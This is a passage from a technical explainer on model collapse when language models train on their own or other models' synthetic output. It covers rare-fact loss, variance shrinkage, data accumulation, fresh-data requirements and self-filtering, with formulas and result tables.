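Rahman and colleagues also found that models can tolerate many fixed wrong labels. They replaced some correct answers in a training set with the model's most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% did little harm in most cases, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in their training text.

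Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes. Accuracy was nearly the same as when they trained on the whole collection with correct answers. They could select the easy problems without an answer key, by how many of the original model's answers agreed. A fallback answer rarely wins on an easy problem, because the right answer usually has most of the votes. However, the model's answers soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left little to learn from, and longer training might still have led to a collapse.

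The simplest protection is to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could choose the stopping point using the correct answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170. Those answers are an external signal, but they affect only how long training lasts, not what the model learns at each step.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to work less well in subjects where people hold common misconceptions. Mistakes in mathematics are often specific to one problem, but a false belief about nutrition, for example, could produce wrong majorities on hundreds of related questions. Those errors would push the model in the same direction from the first training step, and a larger batch would not remove them.

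## Training each model on the last one's text: how rare facts are lost

A model can learn to predict another model's text without votes or rewards. When each generation learns only from the previous one's output, rare words and facts tend to disappear first. This loss is very slow in simple mathematical models with large samples, but small language models have deteriorated within ten generations, partly for reasons unrelated to sample size.

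### Three sources of loss

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the idea widely known. It defines *model collapse* as a process in which the output of earlier models pollutes the training data of later ones, which then represent reality inaccurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

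They name three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling. Any limited set of examples can leave out something rare by chance, though this error shrinks as the sample grows.

The second source of error is the limits of the model. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent two separate clusters of values, so it gives a high probability to the empty gap between them, and more data would not fix this. But if this were the only source of error, it would happen just once, because the next bell curve could reproduce the first one exactly.

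The third is that the training procedure may not find the best weights, even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

Favouring the most probable words when generating text also removes variety from the data before the next model is trained on it.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a model's output, and the next model learns from 1,000 words drawn independently. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is

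(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the next model counts words and uses their frequencies as its probabilities, it gives the missing word a probability of zero. It will never write the word, so no later model can learn it. The frequencies of the remaining words also change by chance until only one word is left, much as some of the coin-toss chains ended at "always heads" or "always tails".

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long this takes. If a word appears *c* times in the original text and every generation draws a sample of the same size, the chance that the word is still present after *k* generations is at least

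1 − exp(−*c*/*k*).

The table uses a more exact version of their formula, for words that make up a tiny part of a large body of text.

| Times in the original text | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

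A word that appears n times in the original text has a 50% chance of lasting about 2.9n generations, unless n is very small. A word that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 15,000 times in 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It would have a 50% chance of lasting more than 40,000 generations.

A fact that appears only once in a collection of text has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation if the next collection is the same size, however large the two collections are. A trillion tokens of web text probably contain many such facts.

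Facts also depend on combinations of words, which are rarer than the words themselves. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) examines models that predict each word from the few words before it, and finds that they often lose a specific phrase before they lose the words in it. Such a model could keep "Darwin" and "barnacles" after losing every sentence saying that Darwin studied barnacles. If a phrase would appear 0.1 times on average in the next collection of text, the chance that it appears at all is at most 10%.

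Neural networks can lose rare information more slowly or more quickly than word counters do. They give every token some probability, so a missing word can return, and they can infer a missing detail from related text. But they also make mistakes that a word counter never would. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that when a very small network learned from Darwin's writing and then from its own output, its coverage of rare words fell to 4% of the starting value by the sixth generation. Much of that loss came in the first generation, because the network misspelled most rare words. A larger sample would also have contained more misspellings.

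### A bell curve that gets narrower

A second standard example uses a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each generation draws *n* values from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. The new curve's variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. The values are, on the whole, closer to their own mean than to the previous curve's mean, so the new variance is on average only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the previous curve's variance.

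With 100 values per generation, the curve keeps an average of 0.99 of its variance each time, so after 100 generations the average is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the original. A few chains with a large variance pull this average up. Most chains keep less, and half of all chains keep less than about 0.13 of the original variance.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, so the average variance across chains stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of an individual chain still falls to zero with probability 1. If each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average would not change, but one rise and one fall together would leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the variance. In the corrected bell-curve example, half of the chains have less than about 0.36 of their original variance after 100 generations.

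They also prove that the expected squared distance between the latest curve and the original grows without limit. This growth comes from rare chains whose variance has become very large. Suresh and colleagues show that the mean of almost every chain settles at some finite value. *Context Collapse* (2026) also proves that the distance itself converges with probability 1, and treats the loss of variance as a separate kind of collapse.

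The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With 100 values per generation, half of the chains have a standard deviation below a tenth of the original after about 450 generations. With a million values, that takes about 4.6 million generations.

The variance never reaches zero if the samples grow fast enough, which according to *Context Collapse* means faster than linearly. For example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, a typical chain loses only about 2% of its variance in total, because later generations add almost no error.

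*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, measures the loss as information and finds that drift in the mean and shrinkage of the variance contribute equally. Under a standard approximation, estimating one number from *n* samples loses about 1/(2*n*) units of information on average, so estimating both the mean and the variance loses about 1/*n*. Each generation therefore loses twice as much information as it would if the variance were already known.

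The paper describes each generation as an optimal step of lossy compression, like repeatedly saving a photograph in a format that discards some detail. A finite sample contains limited information about the curve it came from, and the paper proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on the resulting rate of loss.

It concludes that models that learn from finite samples will inevitably collapse without outside intervention. Collapse may still be slow. If sampling were the only source of loss, the size of modern training sets would make collapse almost imperceptible over a few generations.

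### The original language-model experiment

The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues showed much faster damage. They used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first trained the model on the articles, then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for up to nine generations.

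*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. The later models still did better than the untrained one, so they had learned something useful from the generated text. When a random 10% of the original data remained in each training set, the increase was minor.

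One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a passage on revival architecture that contradicted itself, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. By the fifth generation, the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. They also wrote more text that the first model would almost never have produced, like the coloured jackrabbits. Resampling alone cannot explain this improbable text, because it removes things from a distribution without adding new ones, so errors in the model or its training must have introduced it.

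The researchers also generated text with *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking words at random. Beam search reduces variety even when the model is perfect. It also tends to produce repetition, so they reran the experiment with a penalty for repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause of the decline.

Every generation received the original articles as prompts, so the chain was not completely closed, and it might have deteriorated faster without them. But OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and researchers dispute how closely any such experiment resembles the way developers train new models.

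*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) tried a similar procedure on OLMo-2, a family of larger open models. Training the models further on their own text for several rounds, without carefully selecting that text, improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks at any model size. Failing to improve is a weaker result than collapse, but it suggests that size alone does not make this kind of training useful.

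### When the random numbers repeat

Some rapid collapses have a more mundane cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers often fix the *seed*, the number that determines these draws, so that others can reproduce their results. But with a single fixed seed, vLLM uses the same draws for every prompt in a batch and every prompt in the next generation.

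For example, a token with a favorable random draw at the third position then appears there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable, so with the same draw in the next generation, it appears there even more often.

Liu and Han tested this on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, training a fresh copy in each generation on 2,100 texts from the previous generation. When all prompts shared one seed and every generation reused it, the proportion of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 98% to 15% after three generations. When the shared seed changed each generation, the proportion ended at about 95%. When each prompt had its own seed, it stayed above 99%, even if those seeds repeated from one generation to the next. The rapid loss therefore occurred only when the seed was both shared across prompts and repeated across generations.

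With independent draws, five of the eight models tested changed slowly, which fits the theory. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although nearly all of their four-word phrases were still unique. Gibberish can be highly varied, so a high diversity score does not show that a model still writes coherently. Repeated draws also cannot explain the results for OPT-125m, because its text was generated with beam search, which does not pick words at random.

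### Wrong facts in fluent sentences

A model can lose facts before it loses the ability to write clear answers. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model from Google. In each generation, the previous model continued short passages from WikiText-2, and the next model trained on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. The researchers ran about 15 generations and tested each model on 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including geography and world religions.

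The paper describes three stages. In Stage A, the model largely keeps its accuracy and follows instructions. In Stage B, which the paper calls *knowledge collapse*, accuracy falls but the answers still have the right form. In Stage C, accuracy is 28% or lower, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the output becomes incoherent. When trained only on synthetic text, the model reached Stage B early and went on to Stage C. With 50% synthetic text, it reached Stage B about halfway through the run, and with 25%, later still.

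One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. After four generations of training with 25% synthetic text, the model correctly chose expanding the territories under Spanish control, with a probability of 0.945. After six, it chose escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and added "The text explicitly states". Its confidence had hardly changed, so a user could not have used it to tell that the answer was now wrong. When trained on only synthetic text, the model was producing repetitive fragments by the fourth generation and gave them a probability below 0.1.

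But results on individual questions are noisy. The original model got a question about ancient India wrong, the versions trained on 25% synthetic text got it right for several generations, and then a later version got it wrong again. Average accuracy is more informative, but it started at about 50% at most, so this model had fairly little knowledge to lose.

Keisha and colleagues also tracked how often the model picked the same option regardless of the question, and how closely its answers matched the correct ones in meaning. One automatic measure, which estimates whether an answer follows from the correct one, rose late in the run that used only synthetic text because the long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers. A judge model's score had already fallen to its minimum by the fifth generation.

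The wording of the prompt affected how soon the model failed. On US history, with 50% synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by about generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, by generation 7 with a plain question, and by generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. The researchers suggest that the examples gave the model more surface patterns to copy. The order in which the prompts failed is more reliable than the size of the differences, because the paper's statistical appendix reports an average accuracy of 0.72 for short answers, while its graph of the same experiment goes no higher than about 0.35.

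If a model answers a question correctly in one format but not in another, it has not lost the fact altogether. Some of what looks like lost knowledge may therefore be a lost ability to understand the prompt or present the answer.

The researchers then trained on passages related to world religions and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when they trained on general passages. Over 15 generations, those rates add up to less than one point and about 13 points, respectively. The benefit did not extend to other subjects.

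### Why validation scores can miss the loss

Developers usually monitor training with a validation score, such as perplexity on text that the model did not train on. Rare facts have little effect on this score because it averages over all tokens. Suppose they account for one token in 1,000, and a round of training makes each of those tokens ten times less probable. Perplexity rises by only about 0.2%. If the same round also makes every other token 1% more probable, perplexity instead falls by about 0.8% overall, which counts as an improvement even though the model has become much less likely to produce the rare facts.

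Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for measurements that give an earlier warning. One is *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Another is *representation drift*, which is how far the model's average internal activations move between generations. Zhang measured both on the same 2,000 fixed prompts. In a silent collapse, both shrink before perplexity gets worse.

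Zhang trained a small model on simple children's stories in five runs. In all five, a warning based on entropy or drift came before visible collapse. The warning came at a median of generation 4, usually when entropy fell below half its starting value. Collapse came at a median of generation 6 and was defined as perplexity rising permanently above five times its lowest value.

Part of this lead comes from the definitions, because a fivefold rise is a much stricter threshold than a halving. The timing also reflects the gradual switch to synthetic text, whose share of the training data rose in steps of 25 percentage points and reached 100% only at generation 4. These runs therefore do not show how long a model would last on synthetic text alone.

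Zhang repeated the experiment with WikiText-2 and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The table compares the basic run with one that always included 10% real text.

| Generation | Entropy, basic run | Perplexity, basic run | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
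| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the basic run, perplexity improved for two generations while entropy fell by about a quarter. Generations 1 and 3 had almost the same perplexity, but entropy was much lower at generation 3, just before perplexity doubled.

But the halving rule would not have helped much here. Entropy first fell below half its starting value, 1.74, at generation 4, when perplexity had already clearly doubled. In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below the same threshold at generation 2, yet perplexity never rose above 34 and later recovered. Low entropy can also mean that a model has become better at predicting ordinary text, and small drift can mean that training has settled. Both measurements are more useful as reasons to investigate than as proof of collapse.

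Zhang also tried to repair models saved at different points in one of the children's-story runs. After a little further training on data containing 0.5% real text, the model from generation 2 reached a perplexity of 64 and the one from generation 4 reached 57, but the one from generation 8 got no lower than 124. With four times as many training steps and 10% real text, all of them ended between 37 and 41. Zhang concludes that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible. The results fit this conclusion only loosely, because the model from generation 4, when the warning typically came, was easier to repair than the one from generation 2.

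Neither entropy nor drift shows which facts a model has lost. Developers could check this more directly by choosing a set of rare facts before training begins and asking each generation of the model about them in more than one format.

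## How much outside data stops the loss

If developers keep the original data in every training set, average error stays bounded, at least in simple mathematical models and small experiments. But this does not make later models better than the first, and rare details can still disappear. Fresh data can do more, and the amount needed depends on how accurately models copy one another and how quickly the facts change.

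### Keeping the old data

In many experiments on model collapse, each new synthetic data set replaces the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories of about 470 million tokens. In each round, the newest model wrote a collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

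When new stories replaced old ones in the training set, each generation of models became worse at predicting held-out stories. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more text, so in a control experiment the training set grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than when stories were replaced without enlarging the set.

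OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in these experiments were synthetic. The comparison is still valid because the held-out stories came from the same source. "Real" here means the data that later models are supposed to match.

A simpler problem, fitting a line to noisy data, shows why accumulation helps. Let *w*ₙ be the line that generation *n* fits, and let *e*ₙ be the random error from the noise in one batch of data. If each batch replaces the last, then

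*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ.

The errors pile up, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to *n*.

With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the training set. The rest is what the previous generation trained on, and by itself it would give the same line as before. (This assumes that every batch uses the same inputs.) The new line is therefore

*w*ₙ = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) *w*ₙ₋₁ + (1/*n*)(*w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ) = *w*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ/*n*.

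The *n*th batch adds only 1/*n*² as much squared error as the first. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the control, where the training set grows but contains only the latest model's output, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | New data replace old | Growing set from the latest model only | All data accumulate |
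|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

By generation 100, the original data make up 1% of the accumulated set, yet the error has barely changed since generation 10. So whether the error stays bounded depends on more than the share of real data.

Later models still end up about 64% worse than the first by this measure. Accumulation limits the damage, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) notes that it adds no information to the original batch of real data.

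Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an older type of image generator on photographs of faces, the error kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement. Later models still varied broad features such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

### The dispute over what counts as collapse

In their critique of the field, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Under some definitions, any increase in average error is collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. The rest concern changes such as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare data, content unlike anything in the original data, or a smaller benefit from additional data.

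These differences can lead researchers to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

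Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that replacing all the data is unrealistic, because the data already on the internet stays there after a model is trained. Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers have become better at filtering what they collect. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't forecast a catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but leave open how much and how quickly.

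They also calculate that, if random sampling were the only source of loss, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. But rare facts can disappear long before that.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose a researcher estimates people's average height from a data set in which 10% of the entries are synthetic and 10 centimetres too high. The estimate will end up 1 centimetre too high however much data the researcher collects, whereas with real data alone the error would shrink towards zero. The synthetic entries limit how much more data can help, but they don't make the error grow, so this is compatible with the result on accumulation, which only says that the error stays bounded.

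Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale training on a mixture of synthetic and natural text does not necessarily worsen validation scores, and that the right mixture can improve them substantially. But textbook-style synthetic text did show patterns associated with collapse. These results cover only one round of training, so they cannot show what happens when errors can build up over several generations.

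In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues (2026) used their software, collapsebench, to automate repeated rounds of generating text, selecting from it and training on the result. They applied it to *continual pretraining*, in which an existing model trains further on new text. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when the training data were highly synthetic. Selecting the synthetic text in realistic ways only partly reduced the decline.

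This makes it harder to dismiss collapse as a product of toy models. But it does not refute the forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues, which assumes that real data keep accumulating alongside synthetic data.

### Adding real data in every round

Developers sometimes cannot keep old data, for example because a privacy law limits how long they may store personal information. He, Xu and Cheng studied what to do when each round brings a new batch of real data, but the only trace of earlier batches is the previous model.

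Take the simplest case, estimating an average. Each round combines a real batch with an equally large synthetic batch from the previous model. Let *w* be the weight on the real batch, and let *v* be the expected squared error, measured in units of the error from one real batch alone. The synthetic batch carries the previous model's error, *v*, plus its own sampling noise of 1. In the long run,

*v* = *w*² + (1 − *w*)² (*v* + 1),

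which gives

*v* = (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) / (1 − (1 − *w*)²).

Ignoring the synthetic data (*w* = 1) gives an error of 1. Equal weights lower the error to 0.67. The best weight on the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618, which gives an error of the same size. A weight of only 0.1 on the real data raises the error to 4.3, more than four times the error with no synthetic data.

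Synthetic data can help here because they retain some information from the real batches the developer has discarded. Keeping those batches would be better, since averaging ten of them would give an error of 0.1.

He, Xu and Cheng show that the same formula for the best weight holds across several kinds of statistical model. Simply pooling real and synthetic data is never optimal, and it can be extremely inefficient when most of the data are synthetic.

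The timing of real data also matters. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* finds that, for the bell-curve model, a constant share of real data always works better than a gradually declining share that uses the same total amount, and that the declining schedule eventually fails. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a constant share is enough for convergence in transformers that learn from examples in their context.

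With accumulation, the error doesn't grow indefinitely even though the original data's share falls towards zero. This is probably because accumulation also keeps the older synthetic data, so each new batch has less influence than the last.

### An equation for the knowledge that survives

A developer may care less about average error than about how many facts a model still has. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models this number with three probabilities. The supply, *s*, is the probability that the fresh data contain a given fact. The copying fidelity, *c*, is the probability that a fact passes from one model to the next through synthetic text. The rate of change, *u*, is the probability that the fact stops being true between generations.

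Let *q*ₜ be the share of facts that generation *t* has right. The next generation can learn a fact from fresh data. If the fresh data do not contain it, the previous model must have known it, the copy must succeed, and the fact must still be true. Therefore

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *s* + (1 − *s*) *c* (1 − *u*) *q*ₜ.

The share eventually settles at

*q*\* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*) *c* (1 − *u*)).

| Supply from fresh data | Copying fidelity | Rate of change | Share that survives |
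|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In a fixed world, with a supply of 0.3 and a fidelity of 0.8, a chain that starts with every fact is within 0.02 of its final level after five generations. If copying were perfect, any supply above zero would eventually be enough for the chain to hold every fact, provided the world stayed fixed, since even perfect copies go out of date when the facts change.

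The supply is usually larger than the share of fresh text. In Le's experiments with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when fresh text made up 10% of the training set, it contained 15% as many of the book's rare words as a full-sized set, and at 30% it contained 40%. Even a short passage includes some of the less rare words. Supply and fidelity also vary between facts, so a single value for either is only a rough average.

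### Experiments with fresh text

Le's main experiments used a *trigram model*, which predicts each word from the two before it. Such models are far weaker than modern ones, but a researcher can count exactly what they have learned. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some fresh from the book and the rest written by the previous model.

The table gives results after 12 generations, averaged over five runs. Rare words are those outside the 1,000 most common. Coverage is the number of rare words in the training text relative to the number in the first generation's training text. Perplexity, measured on text from the same book, is a multiple of its starting value.

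| Training data | Rare-word coverage, Darwin | Perplexity, Darwin | Rare-word coverage, *Moby-Dick* | Perplexity, *Moby-Dick* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% | 7.7 | 18% | 4.1 |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 | 87% | 1.2 |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 | 100% | 1.4 |

Fresh text stopped the decline at every level tested, and the first 10% made the largest difference. Coverage in the last row is necessarily 100%, because the original text stays in the training set. Perplexity still rose by 30% to 40%, because the accumulated errors also stayed in the training set.

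Le predicted coverage by simulating random sampling of words, with no adjustable settings. The predictions were within three percentage points of the measured coverage in every generation, so chance omissions explain nearly all the loss in these models.

Random sampling alone did not fully explain the results for OPT-125m, the small Meta model that Shumailov and colleagues had used. Le restarted from Meta's original weights in each generation and trained on passages based on WikiText-2. Over ten generations without fresh text, perplexity rose from 47 to 102 and rare-word coverage fell to 59%, compared with the 33% predicted from random sampling alone. Coverage probably fell less than predicted because the original weights already contained many of these words and reintroduced them at each restart.

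Perplexity levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh text, 56 with 30% and 52 with 50%. The damage with 10% fresh text was more noticeable than in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, where the models also received human-written prompts.

To test the effect of the original weights, Le used abstracts of language-technology papers written after Meta had trained OPT-125m. Fresh text made up 30% of the training text. In late generations, models that restarted from Meta's weights typically gave rare words a probability about 1.6 times lower than models trained only on fresh text did. When each model instead continued from its predecessor's weights, the probability was about 2.3 times lower, and the gap was still growing.

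### When the facts change

Changing the topic of the fresh text between generations had little effect in these experiments. The copied text lacked new words, but the old text rarely became false. Le therefore invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and moved some of them between generations. Fresh text stated where people currently lived, and the previous model generated the rest. OPT-125m had to complete sentences such as "X lives in".

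The table shows accuracy with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. The figures in brackets are the percentages of answers that named a former city.

| People who move per generation | Restart from Meta's weights | Continue from the previous weights | Fresh text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
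| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

When nobody moved, models that kept their predecessor's weights accumulated facts and beat the models trained only on fresh text. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fresh-text models apparently restarted each generation and so learned from only one generation's text. When people moved, the models with inherited weights also retained old cities, and at the highest rate of change they gave a former city for about one person in five.

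Restarted models gave fewer outdated answers, but mostly because they had learned less. Their accuracy was only 19% even when nothing changed, so poor copying reduced it much more than change did.

Le estimated the supply and copying fidelity from the runs in which nobody moved, then used the equation to predict the other runs. With restarted models, for people mentioned a few times in the text, the predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The equation failed for the most frequently mentioned people, because the models hardly ever forgot them and Le could not estimate the two quantities separately. It also described inherited weights poorly, because these do not copy text with a fixed fidelity.

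All of this evidence comes from very small models, and the invented facts are much simpler than real knowledge. It supports the distinction between lost and outdated facts, but it does not show what percentage of fresh text a current model needs.

### Who will supply the fresh data

The equation treats the supply of fresh data as given, but people have less reason to find things out for themselves when a model can answer. Le analyses this with *Rogers' paradox*, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying other people takes less effort than learning directly, so it spreads until so few people learn directly that copying is no longer the better option.

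Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the work of finding it takes away 0.3. People who do the work always get the right answer and end up with 0.7. Asking a model takes no work, so people who ask also end up with 0.7 on average if the model is right 70% of the time. If the model is more accurate than that, more people ask it, fewer write down anything new, and the next model gets worse. If it is less accurate, more people do their own research and the next model improves. Accuracy therefore settles at 70%, and people are no better off than they were without the model.

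The amount of fresh data this requires depends on how fast the world changes. If 5% of facts change between models and copying is perfect, the fresh share of the training text must be

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 12%.

If people write all of the training text, about 12% of them must do their own research. If models write 60% of it directly, that share rises to about 31%, because people's writing is a smaller part of the total. When copying is imperfect, some people must keep doing research even if the facts never change.

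The conclusion that nobody benefits depends on everyone having the same research costs. When Le varied these costs between 0 and 0.6, with models writing 30% of the text, accuracy settled at 81% and the average result was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. The people with the highest costs gained the most.

Making answers easy to check also helps. If checking an answer lowers a person's result by 0.05, and people do their own research whenever the answer is wrong, the average result rises to about 0.93. The people who check also write correct text for the next model.

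Le tested these conclusions only in simulations of the same theory, without real users. Many people produce new information for reasons largely unrelated to whether a model could answer their questions. Scientists run experiments, journalists report events, and developers can pay for data. The argument shows why the supply of fresh text could shrink as models improve, but the exact percentages depend heavily on its assumptions.

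### When a model filters its own text

If fresh data are scarce, a developer might have the model discard its worst outputs before training the next model on the rest. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that this can prevent collapse even when all the training data are synthetic. The model filters its outputs by its own confidence scores, without any external check. Yet *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* concludes that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention.

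The two results concern different kinds of loss. In Fu and colleagues' analysis, errors grow exponentially over the generations when there is neither a filter nor enough real data. A confidence filter can limit that growth if the model is less confident in its mistakes. The other paper analyses information that a finite sample misses, which a filter based only on the model's own confidence cannot restore.

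They also use different measures of success. Fu and colleagues prove limits on error, and a model can have a low average error after losing many rare facts. Suppose a model writes 90 true statements and 10 false ones, and 5 of the true ones concern rare facts. A filter that discards 8 of the false statements and all 5 rare facts raises accuracy from 90% to 98%, but the next model cannot learn those rare facts from the filtered text.

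Filtering can also destroy variety much faster than sampling does. Suppose each generation draws unlimited values from a bell curve, keeps the most probable half, and fits a new curve to them. The standard deviation falls to 38% of its previous value each generation, and to about 5% of the original after three. Without the filter, the standard deviation would stay the same because the samples are unlimited.

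Le's filters had a similar effect on OPT-125m. After ten generations without fresh text, keeping a random half of the model's passages preserved 57% of rare words, while keeping the half to which it assigned the highest probabilities preserved 5%. The model's writing also became repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word phrases per 1,000 words instead of 940.

The trigram models allowed Le to compare more filters. The table gives results for Darwin's book after 12 generations.

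| Which synthetic sentences the filter kept | Rare-word coverage | Perplexity, multiple of starting value |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20% | 7.7 |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 |
| Most likely according to the model itself | 24% | 7.9 |
| Most likely according to a model of separate human text | 2% | 11.2 |
| Most similar to human phrases | 3% | 107.5 |
| Sentences with more rare words | 56% | 12.3 |

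Selecting sentences by the trigram model's own likelihood worked no better or worse than selecting them at random, probably because the likelihoods differed little between sentences. Selecting for resemblance to human text worked much worse. That filter used outside information, but it favored typical text over text containing rare facts.

In Le's experiment, favouring rare words kept more of them but also kept the errors around them. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) reports better results from a related method, which keeps the items that most surprise the model and does not require knowing which ones people wrote. It finds this at least as effective as using human data. The results may differ because surprising items in a mixed collection may often be human-written, whereas all of Le's candidates were synthetic and many of the unusual ones were mistakes.

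Neither Le's results nor the bell-curve example disproves Fu and colleagues' theorem, because likelihood is only one measure of confidence and rare-word coverage only one measure of loss. A confidence filter is most likely to help when mistakes are common and the model gives them lower confidence than correct statements. It will probably do harm when the model gives rare but correct statements the same low confidence as mistakes.

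### Models that train on one another

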